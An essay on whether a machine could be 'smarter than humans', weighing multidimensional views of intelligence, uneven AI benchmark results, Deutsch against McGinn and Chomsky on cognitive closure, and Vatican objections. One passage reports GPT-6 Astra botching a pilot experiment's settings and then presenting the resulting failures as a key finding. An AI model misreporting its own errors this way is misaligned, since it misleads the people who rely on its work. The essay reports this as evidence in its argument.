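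Kelly predicts that no single machine will ever do everything better than we do. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, since we must understand what such a machine would be to deny that anyone will build it. He bases his prediction on the idea that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do nothing as well as a specialist. Suppose that each point of skill requires one unit of resources. The human then needs 15 units and Machine B needs 24. Machine B also faces trade-offs, but it has enough resources to outperform the human at every skill. A superintelligence also only has to outperform people, not specialised machines. A phone can run a calculator and a chess program that no human can match, even though a dedicated chess computer would beat the phone.

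Specialists can also work together. If a third machine scores (3, 3, 8), neither it nor Machine A dominates the human, but a system that sent each task to the better of the two would score (9, 9, 8). Kelly notes that industrial machines as a class outperform us physically, though no single machine does. This distinction may matter less for software, because one program can call another far more easily than one industrial machine can use another.

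Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a looser reply on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* that intelligence is not a single quantity and that progress may run into bottlenecks. But they say that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet humans overwhelmingly outdo chimpanzees, and that a similar gap could open between machines and humans.

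Humans may not be better than chimpanzees on every dimension of intelligence. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee, Ayumu, was better than university students at recalling where numerals had flashed on a screen for a fifth of a second. People who practised the task later caught up. Even if they hadn't, hardly anyone would have called the two species equally intelligent overall, because no sensible weighting makes memory for flashed numerals worth more than language. So Chilson and Schwitzgebel's Model Y is not always available. Some gaps are so wide that every plausible model gives the same ranking, and a machine might exceed us by that much while still being worse than us at a few things. Yudkowsky and Soares's reply establishes only that such gaps are possible if intelligence has many dimensions. Judging whether a machine could surpass us by that much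 requires evidence about brains and machines.

### Who draws up the list

Ranking by dominance requires a list of domains. One reader of Felten's post agreed that we know the component skills of a centre fielder, but asked whether we know those of intelligence nearly as well.

A longer list of domains makes dominance harder to achieve. Suppose the third domain is practical judgement, and that Machine B's 6 is the average of an 8 for judging data and a 4 for judging what a client wants. If we list these separately and the human scores 5 in both, Machine B no longer dominates the human. In the extreme case, where the list includes every computable environment, Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another.

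Bostrom avoids the extreme by requiring superiority only in "virtually all domains of interest", but whether a machine meets that requirement still depends on how the domains are weighted. Counting each domain once is itself a weighting, and the result depends on how the domains are divided. Suppose a machine is ahead of us in 97 domains out of 100. If someone divides each of the other three into 50 narrower ones, the same machine is ahead in 97 out of 247, or 39 per cent.

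People who design tests of AI have to choose which kinds of work to include, and their choices differ. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose eleven fields in which they expect AI to be most valuable, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from his newsletter One Useful Thing, the business professor Ethan Mollick defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer, which leaves out physical work and dealing with other people. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work". Notes from the Circus objects that a translator does not become less intelligent when machine translation lowers her rates.

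Chilson and Schwitzgebel would call all of these lists anthropocentric, and as measures of intelligence in general they are. That matters less here because people who ask about superintelligence mostly want to know whether machines could outdo them at the things people do and care about, and only people can say what those things are.

Much of Crane's objection no longer applies once we define superintelligence by a list of abilities. We can then drop the word "intelligence" and ask whether a machine could be far better than we are at proving theorems, diagnosing illness, negotiating and so on. Crane accepts that there are real questions about what human cognitive capacities are, and a machine that exceeded all of them would be just as remarkable if nobody called it intelligent.

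But evaluation is still a problem within some domains. A proof is either correct or incorrect, whereas one family may find a condolence letter tactful and another may find it cold, and no neutral judge can score it. Mollick had a similar problem when he asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. Mollick could not always tell whether the model lacked taste or he had failed to say what he wanted. In such domains, "better than any human" is clear only after someone decides whose standard applies. Crane's point therefore still applies to tact and taste, but has much less force for mathematics.

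### Savants and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours, either in what it does or in how it does it. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's. AI is the least familiar intelligence we have met, since it did not evolve and has no need to find food or a mate. They expect AI to combine superhuman ability with mistakes that few people would make, even within a single domain.

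Chilson and Schwitzgebel take one of their examples from image recognition. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered version. Critics took this as proof that such programs had never learned the concepts involved. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found a different explanation in 2019 by training a new program entirely on altered images with the wrong labels. It still recognised many ordinary photographs correctly, so the alterations must have contained real information about the objects, invisible to people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the programs' errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a machine's high score on an IQ test is weak evidence of what else it can do.

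They build on the work of Susan Schneider, a philosopher at Florida Atlantic University. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), she describes chatbots as "savant systems", which far exceed people in some respects, such as how fast they can write ten pages, but have defects most adults don't, such as a habit of making up facts. Her term "hyperintelligence" covers both savant systems and superintelligence.

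Schneider argues that AI could become superintelligent without being humanlike. Developers have no reason to slow a system down to match a person, so its strengths will stay superhuman while they repair its weaknesses. In the example above, a machine could go from (9, 9, 2) to (9, 9, 6) without coming near (5, 5, 5). Anyone who expects a machine with normal human abilities to appear first as a warning might therefore wait too long. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that even on the linear model, a machine would have to pass through a human level only overall, not in each ability, as climbers on different routes must all pass the three-quarter mark of a mountain. They deny that this mountain has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

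They think savant systems are much likelier than superintelligence, because people will probably keep some advantages as long as machines are built differently from us. This conclusion goes further than their argument supports. A different design is a good reason to expect a different pattern of scores, but Machine B's pattern also differs from the human one, and its lowest score is still above ours.

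The game of Go gives their prediction some support, however. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against one of the best Go programs, using a strategy that another program had discovered. Go programs had seemed unbeatable for years, yet this one lost to an attack that a good human player would have seen coming.

### The uneven abilities of AI in 2026

Felten predicted in 2017 that machines would surpass humans in one dimension after another, rather than all at once. By late 2026, they were far ahead in some dimensions. AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics that year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It also reports 99.9 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 exploration games, a score that is hard to attribute to stored knowledge.

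The same kinds of model did worse at office work. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 satisfied 82 per cent of the requirements on average and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent.

In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. If the linear model were right, a system that can do research mathematics should be well above this sort of mistake. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view predicts that the same system can show both the ability and the mistake.

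Epoch's result needs careful interpretation. Hong and colleagues had removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and removing tasks that models pass makes it more likely that they will fail all the rest. Epoch's employees are also skilled people doing the jobs they were hired for, and most adults would fail these tasks too.

ShellBench tests AI systems on everyday errands. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that leading systems overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5 per cent of cases. Parents sometimes forget too, but surely less often.

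In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom. He says it solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. Someone who counts understanding a request as part of intelligence would call Astra less intelligent than Mowshowitz does. As Crane would expect, the two could disagree about this while agreeing about everything Astra does.

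There is evidence for the linear model too. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests into a single scale for AI models. It gives each model one capability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a, and chooses the numbers that best fit the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent on that test. One number per model can predict results across many tests only if the abilities the tests measure tend to improve together.

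But even among AI models, the ranking depends on what is measured. Lee puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, by 164 to 167 (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also rank GPT-6 Astra above Fable 5.1 overall, tied for first with another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5. The later models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tie on the index, though they differ by 17 points on Epoch's own tasks.

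The following scores come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

| Test | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (FrontierSWE v2) | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Simulated robot control (RoboDojo) | 64.9% | 29.8% | – |

Fable 5.2 dominates GPT-6 Astra on this list, but neither Fable 5.2 nor Google's Gemini 4 Carbon dominates the other. If we add ShellBench, Fable 5.2 may no longer dominate Astra, because Astra did better than Fable 5.2 in one of ShellBench's software environments and worse in another.

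The index probably works for much the same reason as IQ. Developers build these models in similar ways from similar data, and more computing power tends to improve most of their abilities at once. The index is therefore a reasonable scale for one family of machines, but it doesn't show where a person or a crow would belong.

The uneven scores of 2026 are therefore good evidence against a single scale for both people and machines. But machines' weak spots are changing quickly, so the scores are poor evidence that machines will always have weak spots. Fable 5.1 averaged 65 per cent on Epoch's tasks in October, and its successor reached 82 per cent in November. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety reports that the share of freelance projects AI can complete to a professional standard rose from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent. In simulated robot control, Fable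 5.2 scored more than double its predecessor's 27.6 per cent, although Anthropic had not trained it explicitly for some of the tasks. This suggests improvements can spread from one ability to others.

Progress has not been even, though. GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher on average on Epoch's tasks than GPT-6 Astra had a month earlier, and Mowshowitz complains that problems with understanding requests had returned after they seemed solved. Kelly would see this as a trade-off. A team of models with different strengths, like the pair of machines that scored (9, 9, 8), might avoid it. But on Epoch's tasks in November, a team that sent each job to the best of the six models would still have failed every time.

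## Whether human intelligence already has nothing above it in kind

Test scores can show that a machine does a task better than any person, but not whether a machine could understand something that no person could. The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, thinks no machine could. In his view, minds evolved by degrees until humans crossed a threshold, and any mind past it can in principle understand whatever can be understood. He thinks other minds might be faster than ours or have more memory, but none could be superior in kind. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Colin McGinn think human understanding has biological limits, which a different sort of mind might not share.

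### One machine for every program

Deutsch starts from an idea that Alan Turing published in 1936. Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one square at a time. A finite table of rules specifies, for each symbol and internal state, what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The machine might add numbers with one table and sort names with another.

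A table of rules is itself a string of symbols, so it can go on a tape too. Turing designed a single machine, called a universal machine, that reads any other machine's table and does whatever that machine would do. Every laptop is a universal machine, apart from its finite memory. So is the chip in a washing machine, as Deutsch points out in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Manufacturers once built special circuits for washing machines, but programming a universal chip became cheaper.

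Machines can improve gradually for a long time without becoming universal. Charles Babbage designed his Difference Engine in the 1820s to tabulate polynomials, and a larger one would only have tabulated more complicated polynomials. His later Analytical Engine, which he never finished, could repeat steps and use earlier results to determine what it did next. With enough memory, it would have been universal, meaning it could have run any program. Improving a universal computer can make it faster or give it more memory, but doesn't expand the set of things it can compute.

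People are past this threshold, because anyone who can follow Turing's rules with pencil and paper can carry out any program, though slowly. At one step per second, day and night for fifty years, a person would complete about 1.6 billion steps, which a phone can do in about a second.

### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch applies universality to minds in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), which the forum thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes at length. He gave a fuller version of his argument in *David Deutsch*, a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The argument has five premises and a conclusion.

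1. Minds are physical, and a universal computer can simulate any physical process.
2. The human brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program that another mind can run.
3. Its only hardware limits are speed and memory, and we can add to both.
4. Humans have a general ability to create explanations, with no built-in limit on what they can explain.
5. The world is explicable, so there is nothing that only a superior kind of mind could understand.
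6. So humans can in principle understand anything that any mind can.

The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If Rees means that we lack something else, Deutsch thinks he is in effect denying that the world can be explained, which is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

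Deutsch told Patel that if aliens had a special part of the brain for concepts we can't form, that part could only send signals and alter the concentrations of chemicals. A device that computed the same signals could do the same job inside a human head.

According to The Deep Dish's *Book review*, Deutsch thinks a creature either can create explanations or cannot. This is close to Aristotle's line between humans and other animals, but Deutsch's version involves no immaterial intellect, and he thinks a machine could cross the line too. He is less sure that any true artificial intelligence would be a general-purpose explainer, which he calls a guess.

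### From running programs to understanding

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. Universality is a property of hardware, and a universal computer running a chess program can still only play chess. Deutsch guesses that someone could install a human mind in an ape's brain by making intricate changes to its neurons. If so, apes have good enough hardware but lack the right program, and the first three premises are as true of apes as of us. Those premises therefore can't show that we can understand everything, because that depends on the human program.

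Deutsch thinks this program has no limit because people can question any of their ideas and invent new ones. In a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, he imagined asking someone in 1900 how to generate more electricity. Nobody would have guessed that part of the answer was the uranium atom, and a machine unable to think of uranium would never have invented nuclear power. He concludes that a thinker must be free to consider anything in order to keep making progress.

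The example shows that people in 1900 were not limited in that way, but they might have been limited in others. Even on a universal computer, a program that learns by fitting straight lines to data can revise its lines forever and never consider a curve. Human thinkers went from straight lines to curves and then to curved spacetime, so human thinking is clearly much less restricted than that program, but this doesn't show that it has no restrictions.

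Pinker thinks of intelligence as a gadget that solves certain problems in certain environments. He grants that a universal machine could in theory converse, solve physics problems and change a baby's diaper, but points out that being universal does not equip it to do any of these things. Deutsch agrees that such a machine would mainly lack knowledge, and adds that gaining knowledge takes experiments, which no machine can do instantly, however fast it thinks.

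Patel raised a different difficulty by asking whether adults with very poor literacy could explain quantum computing. He cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults had literacy too poor for tasks like finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch said they could, unless they had brain damage or a similar defect, which he thinks can't account for so large a group. He thinks the rest lack the necessary ideas or the desire to acquire them, and compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn.

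Patel replied that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQs, which suggests that inherited differences matter. Deutsch could accept inherited differences in speed and memory without giving up universality. The greater problem is that Deutsch's answer is hard to test. If someone studied quantum computing for ten years and still didn't understand it, he could say they lacked the right background or didn't really want to learn.

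The fifth premise conflates being natural with being understandable to humans. A fact may have a natural explanation that humans cannot grasp, just as electrons are natural although monkeys have no idea of them. Deutsch has a stronger argument when he objects to treating a problem as beyond us, because people can say this about any unsolved problem, and nothing would prove them wrong until someone solved it.

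### A proof too long to read

Deutsch's conclusion also relies heavily on the words "in principle". He concedes that finding the shortest route through a long enough list of cities could take longer than the age of the universe. A very long proof is a clearer example of how such limits affect understanding.

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a supercomputer to answer a question about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with a² + b² = c². They asked whether someone could colour every whole number red or blue without making all three members of any triple the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof takes up 200 terabytes. Someone who read 20 characters a second without stopping would need

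2 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 20 = 10¹³ seconds,

or about 300,000 years, which is roughly as long as our species has existed.

People can still understand the question and the method, which reduces the possible colourings to just under a trillion cases and rules each of them out. They can also check any line of the proof and understand the program that checks the rest. But nobody has found a simpler reason why the colouring fails at 7,825.

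If the cases in the proof have nothing in common, a mind that read all of it in an afternoon would learn only that each case fails, which we already knew. This fits Deutsch's view, because that mind would have more memory than we do but no deeper insight.

But a million-line proof might contain a pattern that only a reader who could hold every line in mind at once would notice. We could then check each line without ever seeing why the theorem is true, so a difference in memory would produce a difference in understanding. Someone who forgot each line of a ten-line proof on reaching the next would have the same trouble.

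Deutsch would say that we could enlarge our own memories until we saw the pattern too. Perhaps we could, but a person who could hold a million lines in mind would be about as different from us as the imagined reader is. "Humans can understand this" would then mean that humans could become something that understands it. A commenter in the thread on universal explainers makes a similar point about growing up. As a small child, they could have learned the symbol manipulations behind some advanced physics but would have had no idea what the manipulations were for.

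### Limits that come from biology

McGinn states the opposing view precisely in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. A monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat cannot, and a human things that a monkey cannot. McGinn sees no reason for the series to end with a mind that can grasp everything.

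He illustrates this with an imaginary mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It could never think of atoms, so it could never explain how they make ordinary objects behave as they do, though it might notice that the behaviour needed explaining.

McGinn believes we are in this position with consciousness. He thinks some natural property of the brain must explain why we have experiences. Introspection shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain, and examining the brain shows us cells but not experiences. He concludes that we cannot form the concept that would connect the two. But people formed the concept of an electron without ever perceiving one, so McGinn needs a further reason to think that theory can't supply this concept too. He admits that our long failure to solve the problem suggests, but does not prove, that we can't solve it.

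Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which will always elude us. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), he calls the existence of such limits a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. The genes that let us grow arms and legs prevent us from growing wings, and he expects mental capacities to work the same way. Rats can't learn a maze that depends on prime numbers, however much they are trained, and without instruments people can't navigate as ants and bees do. Mysteries therefore differ between species. Chomsky thinks we should be grateful for our limits, because a mind with no built-in structure could not develop any abilities.

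Everyone agrees that human brains have limits, but a superior kind of mind is possible only if some minds could lack a limit that ours have. The limit that Church and Turing proved for logic, for example, applies to every computer, so it does not make us inferior to any machine. Built-in structure also need not restrict what a system can compute, because a universal chip has a fixed design and can still run any program. Deutsch can therefore accept what Chomsky says about rats and reply that rats never reached the threshold.

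This reply assumes that such a threshold for understanding exists, which Chomsky would deny. The comparison with animals is inconclusive for the same reason. It supports Chomsky if we differ from rats as rats differ from simpler animals, but not if we have acquired a different kind of ability.

Daniel Dennett objected to McGinn's comparison on other grounds. He argued that monkeys aren't baffled by electrons because they can't ask what electrons are, whereas we can ask how the brain produces consciousness. *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* defends McGinn by distinguishing linguistic from non-linguistic closure and basing the analogy on animals' non-linguistic limits. McGinn's imaginary mind also shows that a creature could in theory recognise a problem without being able to solve it. His everyday example of a child who can't yet understand the answer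 to a question is weaker support, because the child's limitation is temporary.

### What instruments, writing and other people add

The Conversation's *Human intelligence* describes another argument for permanent limits. Because evolution shaped our brains for survival and reproduction, we should expect there to be some questions they can't answer. One reply is that scientists have never relied on unaided brains.

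Instruments let us detect radio waves and X-rays, which we can't see. Writing lets us keep track of more steps than we can remember. People working together can prove things that none of them could prove alone. The classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of an area of algebra, took about a hundred mathematicians several decades and fills more than ten thousand pages.

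These aids extend our senses and memory, but it is less clear that they extend our ability to form concepts. A telescope can show astronomers an unexplained motion, but someone still has to think of an explanation. If no human could form a particular concept, adding more humans would not change that.

The history of gravity suggests that such blind spots are hard to identify. Galileo and his successors thought they understood something only when they could picture it as a machine whose parts push one another. Newton's theory had masses attracting each other across empty space, which Newton himself considered absurd. Hume thought nature's ultimate secrets would remain hidden forever. In Chomsky's account, scientists eventually stopped expecting the world itself to be intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it.

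But in 1915 Einstein explained gravity as the curvature of spacetime. Changes in the curvature travel no faster than light, so his theory doesn't require masses to act on one another instantly from a distance. This resolved the particular mystery that troubled Newton. Chomsky could reply that nobody can picture curved four-dimensional spacetime either, though physicists use the theory, test it and explain it to students.

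*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) argues, in reply to McGinn, that we may be able to state the correct theory of something even if it never feels intuitively satisfying. McGinn's deep bafflement about consciousness may therefore show only that the right theory would seem strange to us, not that we couldn't find it.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two leading AI researchers argued publicly over whether human intelligence is general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, told a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He said human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, which he said people play badly because they have too little memory and can't explore possible moves fast enough.

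Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he described human brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines that could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He found it remarkable that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

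Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors responded at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that even if brains are roughly Turing-complete, finite time, memory and attention restrict us to a tiny share of possible problems, and that we feel general because we can't perceive our own blind spots. They would drop general intelligence as a goal and aim for systems that can learn to exceed people at anything important we do and fill the gaps in our abilities.

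A calculation supports their claim about the share of problems. Suppose a question depends on n facts, each of which is either true or false. There are 2ⁿ combinations of facts, and a rule must answer yes or no to each, so there are

2^(2ⁿ)

possible rules. With only ten facts there are about 10³⁰⁸. If a brain can store 10¹⁶ bits, which is a generous guess, it has too few possible states to hold a different one for each rule once n reaches 54.

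But nearly all these rules have no pattern, so the shortest way to state one is to list its answers. A mind could only memorise such a list, because there would be nothing in it to understand. Every finite machine would also miss nearly all the rules. The calculation therefore shows that humans are not universal in Legg and Hutter's sense, but it doesn't show that another mind could understand more.

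Much of the dispute is therefore about what "general" means. LeCun uses it for what finite people can actually do, and Hassabis uses it for what a system of the same kind could learn with unlimited resources. Neither definition settles whether a mind could be above ours in kind. LeCun's explanation of our weakness at chess is consistent with Deutsch's view, since it relies only on speed and memory.

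### Learning concepts from a machine

Speed and memory don't fully explain why machines beat us at chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as the best conventional program of its time, but still beat it. AlphaZero had taught itself better ways to judge positions, so researchers could ask whether people can learn them.

Been Kim of Google DeepMind tried this with chess grandmasters, according to 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), which takes the account from a book by the science journalist Grace Huckins. Kim looked for concepts in AlphaZero's play that were new to people, and kept those that a weaker network could learn. She then showed the grandmasters positions from games in which AlphaZero had used them. Afterwards the grandmasters solved more puzzles, and their comments suggested that they partly understood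 what the machine was doing.

This is good evidence that people can learn some concepts they had never thought of. It can't show what proportion of AlphaZero's concepts people can learn, because Kim had already excluded the ones the weaker network failed to learn. She also says chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart in science, where people want to explain a method to colleagues as well as use it.

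The physicist Mario Krenn worries that computers will soon solve physics problems in ways that physicists can no longer understand. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every particle experiment and every chemical reaction. It would transform science, but scientists would still want to know why its predictions were right. Krenn hopes that other tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, will break the computers' solutions into pieces people can follow.

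If people could follow every piece of a solution but never saw how the whole worked, McGinn might conclude that humans can't grasp the key concept. Deutsch could answer that nobody had explained it well enough yet, or that we needed more memory. It would be hard to prove either wrong, because failing to learn something doesn't show that it can't be learned.

Deutsch's view still allows for minds that far outperform ours. A mind that thought a million times as fast as ours could make discoveries much faster than people could follow them, even if we could in principle understand each one. He expects us to add the same technology to our own brains, but Patel doubts that this would be as easy as Deutsch suggests.

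The closure view also allows for minds superior in kind to ours, but it implies that we could say little about them. We could list the problems such a mind solved and check its predictions, much as a monkey might notice that people make a room light up by touching the wall, but we couldn't describe the concepts it used. Locke had the same difficulty with the species he placed above us.

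## Objections to defining intelligence as problem-solving

McGinn and Deutsch disagree about whether any mind could understand more than humans can. Some critics of AI doubt whether a machine understands anything at all when it solves a problem. If they are right, a machine could outdo us at every task without being a higher intelligence. The Catholic Church has developed this objection in detail, using Aquinas's distinction between intellect and discursive reason.

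### Performing tasks and thinking

In January 2025, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on human and artificial intelligence, with Pope Francis's approval. It starts from the goal that John McCarthy set for AI research when he organised a 1956 workshop on the subject. He wanted to make a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human.

The Vatican objects to the assumption that "intelligence" means the same thing for machines as for humans. It argues that human intelligence is a faculty of the whole person. In AI research, a system counts as intelligent if it gives appropriate responses, however it produces them. For example, a machine passes Turing's test if people cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. But the test covers only certain intellectual tasks and leaves out emotion, creativity, and moral and religious feeling. The Vatican concludes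 that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but cannot think.

The criticism of Turing's test supports only a weaker conclusion, that a test which ignores how a system reaches its answers can't show whether the system thinks.

The Vatican therefore also needs an account of what thinking is. Like Aquinas, it holds that reasoning starts from truths the intellect has already grasped, so a system without intellect has nothing to reason from. It also holds that intelligence in its fullest sense includes delight in what is true, good and beautiful. Its more everyday examples include a craftsman who sees in raw material a form that others miss, and a friend who knows the right thing to say. Like Aristotle's contemplation, delight in truth does not count as intelligence under a definition based on achieving goals.

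Thomas Banchoff of Georgetown University writes in Commonweal that the Vatican makes three main claims: human intelligence includes willing and loving as well as calculating, it belongs to a being with a body, and people exercise it in relationships.

The claim that intelligence includes willing and loving is largely a choice about how to use the word. By that definition, a system that loves nothing lacks part of intelligence, whatever else it can do.

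The Vatican says people learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset in a way that no device working only with data can match. But Aquinas ranked angels above humans, even though angels have no bodies and have never been ill. Anyone who accepts his ranking can't use AI's lack of a body to show that it isn't a higher intelligence, so the Vatican's case must rest on AI's lack of intellect.

On relationships, the Vatican says that AI can simulate empathy but cannot replicate it. Banchoff himself says this seems true now but may not remain so. Some of the Vatican's other statements are already out of date. In early 2025 it described AI systems as typically narrow, each built for a job such as translation or predicting a storm's path. By late 2026 a single model could translate, write software and do research mathematics. The next model may always disprove a claim about what AI can't do,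 but it can't disprove the claim that AI doesn't grasp what it is doing, because the Vatican does not accept performance as evidence of thinking.

### Faster than us, without understanding

Francis's successor, Leo XIV, made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching titled *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). In a passage reprinted as *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, he grants that AI systems often surpass human intelligence in speed and computational capacity. But he says that they only imitate some of its functions, and that their power "remains entirely tied to data processing". He argues that they feel no joy or pain, have no conscience and do not understand what they produce. In his view, what developers call learning is statistical adaptation, which can work very well but involves no inner growth.

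Leo also says that developers cultivate AI systems more than they build them, and that the systems' internal representations and computations remain unknown. This seems to conflict with his confidence that the systems understand nothing. If nobody knows how a system represents triangles, inspecting it can't show that it lacks a general idea of a triangle.

Leo says AI systems lack understanding because they lack the emotional, relational and spiritual perspective through which people grow in wisdom. On this view, understanding requires a certain kind of life, so discoveries about how the systems compute would not change his conclusion. His argument will not persuade someone who thinks a being with no emotions could understand geometry.

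Paolo Benanti, in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, applies the same distinction to superhuman minds. Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, calls it a grave error to confuse data processing with wisdom. He allows that machines might reach the functional benchmarks of artificial general intelligence, but he thinks more complex algorithms probably could not give a computer subjective experience.

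These views support a short argument.

1. A higher intelligence would have to grasp truth better than we do.
2. A machine can complete any task by producing the right output, without grasping anything.
3. So a machine could surpass us at every task without being a higher intelligence.

"Task" here must mean something whose result other people can check. If understanding a theorem counted as a task, a machine that understood nothing would fail it.

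The second premise is plausible for many single tasks, since a calculator multiplies without knowing what a number is, but it is less obvious for all tasks together. Nobody could store every right answer in a table, so a real machine has to handle problems nobody prepared it for. To do this, it may have to form general ideas and apply them to new cases. Functionalists, who define mental abilities by what they do, would call this understanding.

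The argument also shows only that such a machine is not necessarily a higher intelligence. The conclusion that no machine could be one depends on the Vatican's further belief that intellect belongs to a spiritual soul.

### Subhuman superintelligence

The mathematician Alexander Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a soul. He wrote the essay soon after OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents produced the proof in 88 hours. It was 166 pages and came with 616,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. As far as Gamburd knew, nobody had read the whole text.

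Gamburd distinguishes a demonstration, which shows someone why a theorem is true, from a certificate, which only makes it certain. For three centuries, with a few disputed exceptions, mathematicians could not have one without the other. This remained true when they first used computers. In the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, a computer checked nearly two thousand configurations, but people had devised the strategy and understood it. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used AI in work on fluids, and Buckmaster explained the main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao by phone in half an hour.

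People can presumably still read OpenAI's proof too. But Gamburd expects machines to produce proofs that nobody could follow in a lifetime. Developers reward a system for any proof that passes the checker, whether or not people can understand it.

Mathematicians already rely on many results they haven't checked. Gamburd compares such a result to a promissory note, because anyone with the right training could read the proof. If a proof were unreadable, mathematicians would have to accept the theorem on authority, as medieval Christians accepted articles of faith.

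Gamburd calls the source of such theorems a "subhuman superintelligence". The phrase draws on the art historian Erwin Panofsky, who said that people have contrasted humanity both with what is less than human, which makes humanity a value, and with what is more, which makes it a limitation. Gamburd thinks AI is outside the human rather than above it. It calculates faster than any of us, so it lacks our limitation, but it also lacks the learning and respect for moral values that Panofsky meant by humanity.

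The phrase describes the machine in the Vatican's argument well, but unreadable proofs would not show that any real machine fits the description. A dog can't follow Euclid's proofs, though Euclid understood them. If no human could follow a machine's proof, the machine might understand nothing or far more than we do, and the proof could look the same to us either way. Gamburd mostly assumes that the machine lacks understanding, but he needs a separate reason to think so.

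### Prediction and safety

Functionalists can reply to all these critics that a machine's effects depend on what it can do. Someone who loses to a chess program has lost whether or not the program understands chess. In Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Andrea Miotti describes superintelligence as AI that is vastly more capable than humans, fully autonomous and able to overpower national security institutions. A machine could fit this description without understanding or feeling anything, and calling it subhuman would not make it less dangerous.

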